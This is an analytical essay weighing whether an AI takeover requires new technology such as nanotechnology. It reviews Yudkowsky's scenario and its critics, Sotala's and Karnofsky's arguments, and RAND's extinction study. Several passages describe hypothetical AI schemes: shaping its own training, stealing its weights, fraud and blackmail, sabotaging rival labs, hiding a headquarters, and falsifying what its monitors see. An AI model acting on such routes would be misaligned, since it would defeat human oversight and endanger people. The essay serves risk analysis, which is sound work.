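# Does an AI takeover need a new technology? The many-paths reply and its critics

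## The objection to takeover by new technology, and the reply

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources against the will of humans. Takeover and human extinction can each happen without the other. AI systems that ran governments, armies and industry could leave people alive with no say in their own future. A person could also use AI to make a weapon that killed everyone, with no AI in control of anything. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), sees the fundamental danger in this second direction, in the raw power that advanced AI will confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

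Most accounts of AI takeover involve a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In some of the best-known accounts, this AI invents a new weapon, and critics have focused their objections on the weapon. Defenders answer that the weapon was only an illustration, and that an AI could take over using existing robots, weapons and institutions, along with people it hires.

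### Yudkowsky's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has told versions of the most influential story of takeover by new technology since at least 2008. Critics usually quote the version in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that roughly matches or exceeds human abilities across the board) will kill everyone.

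In the story, an AI gains access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the corresponding proteins and mail them back. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a primitive molecular-scale factory, which builds better machines. Yudkowsky calls the end product "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic robots with stiff, diamond-like structures. The robots copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They ride the jet stream around the world, enter human bloodstreams, hide there, and kill everyone at a preset moment.

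Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. His more general claim is that an AI with enough cognitive power and a moderately good channel to the outside world would not find it hard to reach overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". He uses nanotechnology as his example because researchers have worked out in some detail what looks physically attainable. But if nobody can build the machines, or if a superintelligence would need thirty years of laboratory work to build them, the example no longer establishes the lower bound, and the general claim needs other support.

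In the story, the technology supplies four things.

- **Speed.** Machines that copy themselves multiply exponentially, and forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion. Yudkowsky holds more broadly that nothing guarantees humans a timescale on which they can react.
- **Independence from human industry.** The robots need air and sunlight. An AI that killed its human workers while it still relied on power stations and chip factories would soon lose its own hardware.
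- **Surprise.** The machines are too small to see, and the only human accomplice does not know what the beaker contains.
- **A strike that settles the matter.** Everyone dies at once, so nobody remains to retaliate, switch off the computers or rebuild.

One invention provides all four. An army of robots, by contrast, might be decisive but slow to build and impossible to hide.

### What building with atoms has achieved

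The most detailed objection comes from a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials and writes as titotal. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, found no scientific literature behind the phrase and traced the idea to a small research field, diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Mechanosynthesis uses a tool to press a chosen molecule against a chosen spot, whereas ordinary chemistry lets molecules collide at random until they react. A builder could in principle use it to assemble a solid object a few atoms at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler championed the broader idea of molecular-scale factories, and in the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, to build one. They planned to demonstrate the basic reaction on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, all by 2023, with commercial nanofactories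 following by 2030.

The Nanofactory Collaboration's intended product was less ambitious than the technology Yudkowsky describes. *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a device that might sit on a desk, take in simple hydrocarbons such as propane, and draw electrical power and cooling from outside, so it would still depend on human industry. Robots that live in the open air need everything this device needs, plus a way to collect their own energy and raw material and to move about.

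Of the group's theoretical papers, titotal examines most closely one in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and is supposed to leave them there. To do so, the tool's bond to the pair must break while the pair's new bond to the surface holds. In the calculations, attaching the pair is easy, because the system's energy falls by about 3 electronvolts (the usual unit for single chemical bonds) when the pair touches down. Withdrawing the tool takes about 5 electronvolts, which a mechanical pull can supply, but it takes less energy for the pair to come away with the tool than to stay behind. In simulation, a germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. A later paper from the same programme reported that the germanium tool always worked. titotal found this odd but did not claim the expertise to rule it out. The calculations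 also showed that two such tools would fuse if their loads met, or strip hydrogen from each other, which is a difficulty for a plan that requires vast numbers of them side by side.

Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental team to join the project. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few poorly resolved images. When the probe of an atomic microscope loses its sharp end on silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface restores it. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the probe to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. They switched to silicon, where they mechanically flipped atoms from one position to another but never deposited any. Based on this record, titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it arrived at all. Moriarty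 called Yudkowsky's scenario very far off.

The 60 years refer to work by human researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about a superintelligence. titotal does consider AI, but only over the next decade or so and assuming that AI does not rapidly improve itself. Within those limits, titotal argues that the bottleneck is simulation and lab work, not thinking. Accurate quantum simulations can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and people must order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed.

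Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that the relevant question is whether a million superintelligences could find a solution within a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that some very powerful nanofactory-like device would appear, but only about a 5% chance of one made of diamondoid. titotal still thought the superintelligences could not do it, because an AI that employs people in a laboratory would work at human pace, and one that does without them would first have to build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and years. Kokotajlo thought such a laboratory might take less than a year, and no more than a few years, if an obedient nation built it. Neither figure rests on a model, and Kokotajlo said the same of both sides' numbers. He also remarked in passing that if nanotechnology took the AIs ten years or more, they would probably have better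 ways to take over, which is the many-paths reply in brief.

### Whether the machines can come out right on the first attempt

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI sends off its DNA sequences, a stranger mixes the results in a beaker, and the factory works. In the online debate of 2023, critics raised the separate objection that nobody, however intelligent, could design a wholly new kind of molecular machine without measuring how those particular molecules behave, because the necessary data do not exist. They compared the problem to particle physics, where only an accelerator can show what happens at very high energies. Trying ten thousand designs in parallel would not help much if they all depended on the same missing knowledge. The AI would need to design, test and correct repeatedly, which takes time and leaves traces that people might notice.

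Yudkowsky points to AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which silenced earlier doubts about whether a superintelligence could solve that problem. The critics reply that proteins are an unusually easy case because they are all made of the same few building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape is far from knowing what it will do. The scenario's defenders argue more convincingly that the AI need not predict every molecule. It can search an enormous space of designs for the few whose behaviour is easy to predict, much as an engineer can rely on a water pipe without predicting the turbulence inside it. It could also design the first molecules to carry out experiments themselves. When pressed for odds on whether a superintelligence could succeed with no prior experiments of its own, one defender declined to bet either way at even money, but would have leaned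 towards yes if forced.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* assumes that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, so it would have to apply abilities learned elsewhere. Both camps therefore rule out repeated trial and error, but they disagree about how far knowledge of ordinary chemistry applies to new machinery.

Another objection concerns what the machines could do once they existed. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay from April 2023, examines the supposed advantages of tiny self-copying robots over living cells. One obstacle is that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a robot that needed a scarce element would face the same kind of limit in the wild. Yudkowsky's robots, built from the main elements of the air, would avoid this obstacle but have far fewer materials to choose from.

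### Experiments since 2025

titotal described the field as fairly dead. It had in fact moved into a company. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by the chemist Damian Allis, recounts that the academic papers stopped in 2011 and gave way to patent applications, and announces the first experimental paper from his employer, CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa.

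Much stronger results followed in May 2026, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). A scanning tunnelling microscope usually holds one sharp probe above a flat surface. The team instead stood many tall molecules on a surface and lowered a broad, flat silicon chip over them. Each molecule holds a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom set in a small diamondoid cage. The team first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, exposed the carbon pair, pushed chip and molecule together with the voltage off, and pulled them apart. The carbon stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Harder steps, such as adding a second pair to lengthen a chain beside an existing one, succeeded 84% to 97% of the time. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

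This makes part of the 2023 review out of date. A tool can now reliably leave its load behind, the step that had looked too hard. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, so their programme has produced its first real construction after some twenty years. The work is still a long way from a factory. It was done on silicon at four degrees above absolute zero, and both this paper and its companion are preprints from the company itself. Errors also accumulate. If each step succeeds 93% of the time and nobody repairs the mistakes, a sequence of 100 steps comes out right about once in 1,400 tries.

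The same experiments are the best evidence available on the first-attempt objection, and they give some support to both sides. Cowie and colleagues computed which bond would break as the tool withdrew, and the two candidates came out almost equal, at 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts. Only the experiment showed that the germanium bond breaks nearly every time. The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, and in the others it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. At that success rate, the team could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five steps.

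They then swapped the germanium atom for carbon, because the calculated strength of that bond was 5.488 electronvolts, well above that of the competing bond, and they shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials and never left carbon behind. Calculation failed to settle the outcome when the bond strengths differed by a few hundredths of an electronvolt, but it guided the team well when they differed by about three tenths. An AI that restricted itself to designs with wide margins could skip some experiments. The company's chemists still had to measure hundreds of interactions to learn which margins matter, for structures of only a few atoms.

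By late 2026, the objection has weakened somewhat as a claim about what physics allows, but it is largely unchanged as a claim about whether an AI could succeed secretly, quickly and on its first attempt.

### The many-paths reply, and two claims that resemble it

The reply is that nanotechnology was one example of how a superintelligence could win. An AI that could not build it would instead use existing robots, weapons and institutions, and hire people, as in Kaj Sotala's scenarios. Since a takeover needs only one of these paths to work, showing that one technology is infeasible does little to reduce the risk.

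This is a disjunctive argument, meaning that its conclusion holds if any one of several conditions holds, whereas a conjunctive argument needs all its conditions to hold. Writers on AI risk use "disjunctive" for three different claims, and a defence of one is easily mistaken for a defence of another.

The many-paths reply concerns *means of takeover*. Given an AI that is capable enough and wants control, it could get control in several ways.

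A different claim concerns *sources of dangerous capability*, the ways an AI could become dangerous in the first place. *AGI Ruin* lists several. An AI might have permission to build molecular machines, or might reach the internet and pay someone to assemble them. It might hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or be able to manipulate people through any two-way channel. It might also improve itself until it could do one of these things. The first two depend directly on nanotechnology, so refuting the claim that an AI could use nanotechnology would rule them out. Hacking and manipulation would remain, but they give an AI power over computers and people, and a further argument must show how that power becomes control of the world.

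The remaining claim concerns *ways for safety efforts to fail*. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, argued in 2022 that many separate things must go right for humanity to survive, among them technical solutions, sound conduct inside the teams that build AGI, and coordination between countries. On his argument, failure in any one of them is enough for ruin, and he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He granted that the factors are correlated through the general competence of human institutions, which makes survival more likely than multiplying the separate chances would suggest. A critic in the discussion pointed out that Soares had assumed, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity.

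The means of takeover matter to that unlisted premise. If safety efforts can fail in a dozen ways, an uncontrolled AI becomes likely, but that gives no reason to think the AI could beat the people who try to stop it. If no means of takeover worked, it could still do great harm. A critic who rules out nanotechnology therefore weakens a premise that Soares's list relies on, but not the list itself, and a defender who responds with the list hasn't answered the objection.

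## The case that takeover needs no new technology

Defenders who set nanotechnology aside make three kinds of argument that an uncontrolled AI could beat the people who tried to stop it. Some list the routes it could take to power. Others estimate how many AI workers the world's computers could run. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a much stronger player wins even when nobody can predict its moves. These arguments have different premises, so an objection that weakens one may not affect the others.

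### Sotala's list of routes

Kaj Sotala drew up the most systematic list in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He thought most discussion had settled on a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that the story depends on many details, any of which could turn out to be wrong. Sotala therefore broke the story into parts and looked for alternatives to each one. The table below follows his summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*.

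| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How large is the AI's advantage? | Decisive, or major |
| How capable is it when it turns against people? | Anywhere from barely to extremely capable |
| Where does its power come from? | Sudden growth of one AI (spare hardware, faster running, self-improvement); growth of a group of AIs; a few crucial capabilities (biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation); a gradual shift of power to AIs |
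| How does it become free to act? | It escapes; people release it, for profit, crime, principle, desperation or because they trust it; or it stays confined while people do whatever it advises |
| How many AIs are there? | One, or several |

The first row concerns strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let an AI achieve complete world domination. Sotala thought this was too strict a test of danger, since an AI could destroy itself in an attack that also destroyed most of humanity. He added the *major strategic advantage*, a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

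An AI with a major advantage might therefore do terrible harm without taking over anything. It might also act early, because if two AIs could each win given enough preparation, each has a reason to move before the other does, even at poor odds. In one of Sotala's example scenarios, several weak AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. That scenario describes an AI catastrophe, but it is not evidence that an AI could take control.

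The third row matters most to the dispute about new technology. An AI with the abilities needed for a takeover would be as dangerous as a superintelligence, even if it were mediocre at everything else. How much ability it needs depends on the defences it meets. For example, the same skill in biological warfare is more dangerous in a world with poor vaccines. Sotala adds that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal.

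One of his scenarios involves no escape and no new weapon. Google starts basing its product and strategy decisions on an AI's advice. The advice is good, and the company becomes more powerful. The AI nudges Google into increasingly questionable steps that add to its power, and by then society can't stop the company. Meanwhile, code that the AI wrote, which people find hard to understand, detects other groups' AI projects and subtly sabotages them. Google becomes the dominant power in the world, while the AI behind its decisions is still officially only an adviser.

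Each step here is easier to imagine than a beaker of self-assembling robots. But they all have to happen. Google's managers must keep taking the advice when it starts to look questionable, no court or government may break the company up, and the sabotage must go unnoticed in every rival laboratory, including those that armies run. Each entry on the list is thus a conjunctive argument in its own right, and *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the rule for each kind. A conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable condition. A disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable entry. It also can't exceed the sum of its entries:

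max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one path works) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

Ten paths with a one-in-a-thousand chance each give a total between 0.1% and 1%, depending on how much they overlap. Sotala's table yields 48 combinations even without its second row and finer divisions, but that number has no bearing on the probability, because many of the combinations may be nearly impossible. The entries can also overlap. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four routes to a decisive advantage and points out that they could occur together, since an AI that had slowly gathered power might later find a way to make itself far stronger. Adding up the chances of overlapping routes counts some futures twice.

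The list is therefore only as good as its best entries, and those are still sketches. A commenter on Sotala's scenarios objected that they left out many necessary steps. Years later, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their present abilities to a catastrophic threat. Sotala did answer the complaint that the danger depends on one unlikely story, but to show that the danger is large, someone has to work out whether at least one of his entries holds together.

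### Karnofsky's count of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out one takeover scenario in which the AIs are no cleverer than people. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he sets aside why AIs would attack. He supposes that humans somehow keep building AIs that have human-like research and planning abilities and cooperate to overthrow humanity, and he asks who would win. By defeat he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

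Each of his AIs can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes an enormous amount of computation, once, and running a copy takes far less. The danger is that whoever trained the system already owns enough hardware to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation an AI would need by comparison with biological brains. He assumed that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year.

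That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. It is also about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at five billion. He expects the number to grow. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more of themselves on the hardware they had, until they numbered in the billions.

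Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and using the central figure would cut the total to 30 million copies. But his training figure is at the low end of the report's range for what might be needed, and he notes that the report's central assumptions together would produce more copies than his own.

Karnofsky's figure is a 2022 extrapolation about a system of the 2030s, and it is sensitive to the size of the training run. If the same kind of AI took a thousandth of the computation to train, its owner could run about 300,000 copies. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book imagines a near-future AI running on a similar number of specialised chips, 200,000, which they liken to 200,000 brains with shared memories. An AI on that scale would be a quite different adversary from the one Karnofsky describes. A few hundred thousand tireless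 experts would amount to one more very large technology company, which governments know how to deal with, at least until it grows.

The argument also needs the copies to act together, and Karnofsky gives little support for this. He mentions in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. Critics say that companies and governments will have their own AIs, which would balance any hostile ones. He answers that what matters is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. That is true if all the AIs take the same side, which he assumes. If half of them defended their owners, the humans would have the advantage by the same measure.

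He discusses shutdown more carefully. The copies run in buildings that people own, and he grants that if their hostility became obvious, humans could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", a site where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property in their own names. They might hack the company that runs them and appear to be working on its business. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government. Once established, the headquarters would need only enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive, as many small countries do today.

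Karnofsky thinks a world that restricted AI to a small part of its computing power would face a different danger. He describes such a world with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could recruit a few people and rent hardware that nobody else's AI was competing for.

Karnofsky calls the appendix describing these possible courses of action speculative. All of them require the AIs to hide until their headquarters can survive discovery, while hundreds of millions of copies keep a secret that any one of them could reveal. He replies that revolutions also give some warning, yet people quickly start fighting when they see a chance to win together. That makes a sudden uprising plausible, but it gives less reason to think that a site with its own servers, factories and weapons could be built beforehand without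 anyone working out what it was for.

### The stronger player, and the story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on an argument that doesn't depend on how a takeover would happen. A person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves. But "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call", they write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think we can likewise be confident that humanity would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

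Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives an example of how a modest edge becomes near-certainty. Chess ratings convert into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the stronger player's rating lead

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated 3358. The 476-point gap gives the program an expected 94% of the points in each game. If 94% is treated as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%. Each move gives the weaker player another chance to make a mistake, and the mistakes add up.

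The book illustrates the claim with a story, retold in SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and has it work overnight on famous mathematical problems. Sable shapes its answers so that the next round of training will reinforce its own plans in every later copy. Galvanic then sells access to Sable, and the copies inside its customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's trained parameters and get 2,000 chips through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted capacity.

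For several months Sable relies on means that exist or nearly exist. It earns money as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video for job interviews. It runs scams, equips criminals, sets up social media personas through human proxies, and has an intermediary put advanced robots in a remote barn. It also bribes researchers and funds questionable laboratories. Its main worry is that someone else will build a rival AI, so it corrupts other companies' training runs and starts scandals among their staff.

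Sable cannot reach some military laboratories, whose networks have no outside connection, and it still needs people to run the power stations and chip factories. To weaken human control while choosing whom to save, it builds a specialised copy of itself to design a virus. The virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco and causes a mild cold, followed about a month later by twelve kinds of cancer. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The survivors depend on Sable's smaller sibling for personal cures, and factories make humanoid robots to replace the dead. Three years after it left the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself, becomes a superintelligence, and develops molecular machines in about a week.

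Humanity has therefore lost before the nanotechnology arrives, and the takeover would still happen without it. The virus is harder to remove from the story, because it ends the resistance to automation and makes the survivors dependent on the AI. It is also a weapon that was designed on a computer and works as intended on its first release, all over the world, so the first-attempt objection to Yudkowsky's earlier scenario applies to it too. Biology is better understood than diamondoid machinery, and the virus needs no new kind of factory, but the story still depends on an invention.

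Sable also starts with imagined abilities. It has long-term memory, it thinks better the more chips it runs on, and it reasons in strings of numbers that its makers can't read. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, changed these features when it made a video of the story for its channel AI in Context. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video's Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, which it retrains by itself. The video's makers concluded that more capable versions of existing systems might be enough to create the danger. Their version is closer to Karnofsky's population of copies and depends less on one extraordinary mind.

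Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of their takeover story illustrations and predict only that humanity loses. Their online supplement *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* responds to readers who want to block the routes in the story. If governments locked down DNA synthesis and secured the internet, they argue, a superintelligence would found a religion, buy robots to build its own secret laboratory, or most likely use some channel that nobody can foresee today. A critic can examine the first two routes, but the last rests entirely on the analogy with chess. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack this kind of answer in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

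Some older objections have weakened for reasons that don't depend on the analogy. Critics used to ask how an AI would get onto the internet or into contact with a factory. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thinks the question is now absurd, since people connect their AIs to everything and investors will compete to build automated factories. An AI that needs a channel to the outside world will probably have one, but it is still unclear whether it could use that channel to take over.

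Comparisons with chess favour the stronger player, because both sides start with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would happen if the sides started unequal. DeepMind's AlphaZero has an estimated rating of 3500. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, taking away AlphaZero's queen would reduce its rating to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. This estimate comes from piece values, not games, and may be too low. Standard chess programs train from even positions and look for moves that a perfect opponent couldn't punish. A program trained to start a queen down and set traps for weaker players would presumably do better. Still, starting material matters, because humans begin with the power stations, the armies and the off switches, and nobody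 knows how much intelligence it takes to make up for that.

Luck also counts against the analogy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argued that real-world actions have such uncertain effects that an intelligence advantage shows only on average and over a long time. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to predict the weather a year ahead. On this view, a struggle for control of the world might be a single contest that the more intelligent side could easily lose.

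Gwern's match calculation suggests that a stronger player's advantage depends on how many chances it gets. An AI that makes thousands of small decisions, and can survive losing many of them, benefits from averaging, but one that must stake everything on a single attack does not. In the Sable story, for example, the virus gets out with a good deal of luck, including a distracted security monitor and bagpipe-playing neighbours. Even AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, but a player with many games ahead of it can recover from that. The argument from the stronger player is therefore strongest for a gradual takeover and weakest for the sudden strike that made nanotechnology so attractive to storytellers.

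### If computation limits planning too

The computation needed to simulate molecules exactly rises steeply with the number of particles, which is part of the case against nanotechnology. Strategy may have the same difficulty, because a planner who wants to know how a government will react to a move must also consider how the army, the markets and foreign powers will react to the government, and the possibilities multiply with every step. If computation limits molecular design, it could also limit planning, and a superintelligence might then see only a little further ahead than a good general staff.

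A limit that capped an AI's ability both to invent and to plan would hurt the argument from the stronger player more than a flaw in any particular weapon would. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a blocked AI would find another channel, they assume it plans vastly better than the people blocking it. Under such a limit, the AI would lose both its invention and its means of replacing it.

Gwern's essay answers a general form of this worry, raised by the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam argued that interesting problems get harder so quickly that extra intelligence would bring little, and his main example was computational chemistry. Gwern replies that complexity theory describes exact solutions to the worst cases, which hardly anybody needs. No one has found the shortest possible tour of the world's 1,904,711 cities, but by 2007 a known route was within 0.0474% of the shortest length. He also cites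 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that robots could defeat humanity without solving such problems perfectly, as long as their rules of thumb were better than people's. Small advantages also matter a great deal in competition, as when a racehorse wins by a fraction of a second.

These replies show that steep difficulty does not make an AI weak, but not that an AI would plan far better than people do. A computer can calculate the length of a proposed tour instantly and keep improving the tour, but scoring a plan to deceive a government requires either a good model of the government or trying the plan. A commenter on Gwern's essay added that complexity remains a decent guide to difficulty. Knowing that sorting a list takes little computation, or that there is no known quick method for simulating quantum mechanics, tells a person which task will be harder.

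Limits on computation are much less of a problem for Karnofsky's argument. His AIs plan as well as capable people, and capable people exist, so no law of computation can forbid that level of ability. The AIs' advantage comes from copying, and running twice as many workers takes only about twice the hardware. Gwern similarly observes that producing a human Go champion takes millions of children and fifteen years or more of training, whereas anyone with the software can copy AlphaZero onto another machine. When work divides into many separate jobs, as in earning money, writing software or running warehouses, output grows almost in proportion to the number of workers.

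A limit on planning would still make the copies harder to direct, as it does for any large organisation, and a shortage of chips would reduce their number. But pointing out that some problems are hard doesn't answer the claim that a very large population of ordinary minds would be hard to beat.

Gwern also points out that an agent can often avoid a hard problem by solving an easier one that serves the same purpose. Warehouse owners paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that robots that see worse than human workers can still find their way. The US National Security Agency rarely has to defeat good encryption by mathematics. It has intercepted computers in the post to plant devices in them, tapped fibre-optic cables and obtained keys through legal orders. Gwern quotes a remark usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control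 unstable ones. Similarly, an AI could avoid having to forecast what a rival laboratory will do if it already controlled the system that the laboratory consults.

An AI may be able to avoid a hard technical problem by solving an easier one, which is a good reason to doubt that ruling out one technology rules out takeover. This works only if an easier problem exists and its solution is good enough. Using robots instead of molecular machines makes the design problem easier, for example, but someone then has to mine the metal and build the factories.

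### Takeover by advisers and robots

One scenario from the online debate of 2023 involves no new weapon. It assumes that a hostile, vastly superhuman AI already exists and is initially confined to a supercomputer. Several of its steps resemble ones described by Sotala and Karnofsky. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also thinks that no nanotechnology is needed.

1. An AI company uses the system as an adviser on how to spend its money and train its models. The staff don't understand the adviser, but its advice works.
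2. The adviser encourages the company to keep it secret, so as to protect its lead, and supplies a steady flow of improvements.
3. It secretly breaks into rival laboratories in the United States and China and puts copies of itself inside their best systems, which still look like separate products. Alternatively, the rival AIs have hostile goals of their own, and one of them strikes a bargain with the rest.
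4. Some laboratories find their adviser frightening and shut it down. They fall behind, and those that kept theirs set the pace.
5. The AIs persuade a laboratory to build useful robots and drones. These make a lot of money, so many people welcome them.
6. Within a few years Russia, China and the United States all depend on such machines for their economies and their armies. The AI may provoke a war to keep up the pressure to automate.
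7. People can no longer follow events without help from AIs, and the AIs falsify what reaches the screens of the experts who are supposed to monitor them.

The last step is modeled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing technicians normal readings. By then humans have lost control of the world, and the AI decides separately whether to kill them. It could use the military drones, a virus or a war between human powers. Since the AI needs human workers until robots can replace them, the scenario treats automation as harder than killing.

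In Yudkowsky's story, nanotechnology gives the AI speed, independence from human workers, surprise and a single decisive strike. This takeover has none of that speed. Robots that humans pay for and build make the AI independent of human workers. Everyone can see the machines, so the AI achieves surprise by hiding its intentions. It doesn't need a single decisive strike because it already controls the army and the economy.

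Defenders of this picture compare it with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which a few large advantages in weapons and resistance to disease upset a delicate balance of power through messy battles and setbacks. They also point to chimpanzees, whose numbers have fallen by about 80% in a century although killing them is illegal. Neither comparison is close, because the Spaniards arrived from outside with their own steel, whereas the AI begins inside a machine that its opponents own, and chimpanzees had no say in whether humans came into being.

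Companies and governments might take most of the steps in the scenario for ordinary reasons. The third step is doubtful because the AI must subvert every leading laboratory without anyone proving it for years, even though the laboratories are in countries that spy on each other and would be glad to expose a rival's compromised system. In another version, the AIs bargain with each other instead of breaking in, but all of them must then be hostile and trust one another with the secret.

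The scenario could unfold over twenty years, and its defenders concede that the extra time would make it easier for people to notice, cooperate and restrain AI development. But they argue that it would also give rival groups time to see what is happening and start racing, and that as long as humans compete, each group has a reason to hand more decisions to systems it doesn't understand. In this argument, competition between humans plays the role that the diamondoid bacteria played in 2022, so a world that managed to coordinate would block this path without having to show that any technology is impossible.

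## The case that every path needs the same scarce things

The takeover stories that use only existing means begin very differently. Karnofsky's copies rent property for a headquarters, Sable bribes researchers and works through an intermediary, and the adviser waits for a company to build robots. Later the stories become more alike, because in each one the AI has to act on the physical world through other people's hands or machines and hide its purpose until nobody can stop it. Eventually it also has to keep its own hardware running without the people it has defeated.

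Critics of the many-paths reply think these common needs greatly weaken it. If every path requires the same thing, they all fail when that thing is missing, however long the list. A takeover then requires "S and (A or B or C)", where S means that the AI gets what the paths share, so the chance that any path succeeds can't be higher than the chance of S. These critics have to show both that every path needs the thing and that an AI would struggle to get it. Every path needs computers, for example, but computers already exist, so that need makes no path less likely.

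### RAND's three threats

The most systematic search for such requirements came from RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. It published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat".

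They counted only the death of every human being, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't qualify. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. None of these needs molecular machines, though an engineered disease would be partly an invention, like Sable's virus.

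For nuclear weapons, the team considered three ways an AI might bring about their use. A government might put AI into the chain of decision, an AI might deceive officials with propaganda or falsified technical data, or it might break into weapons systems with weakened safeguards. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's finding of "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction by any of them. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues that even if an AI fired them all, people would be too numerous and too scattered for the blasts to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

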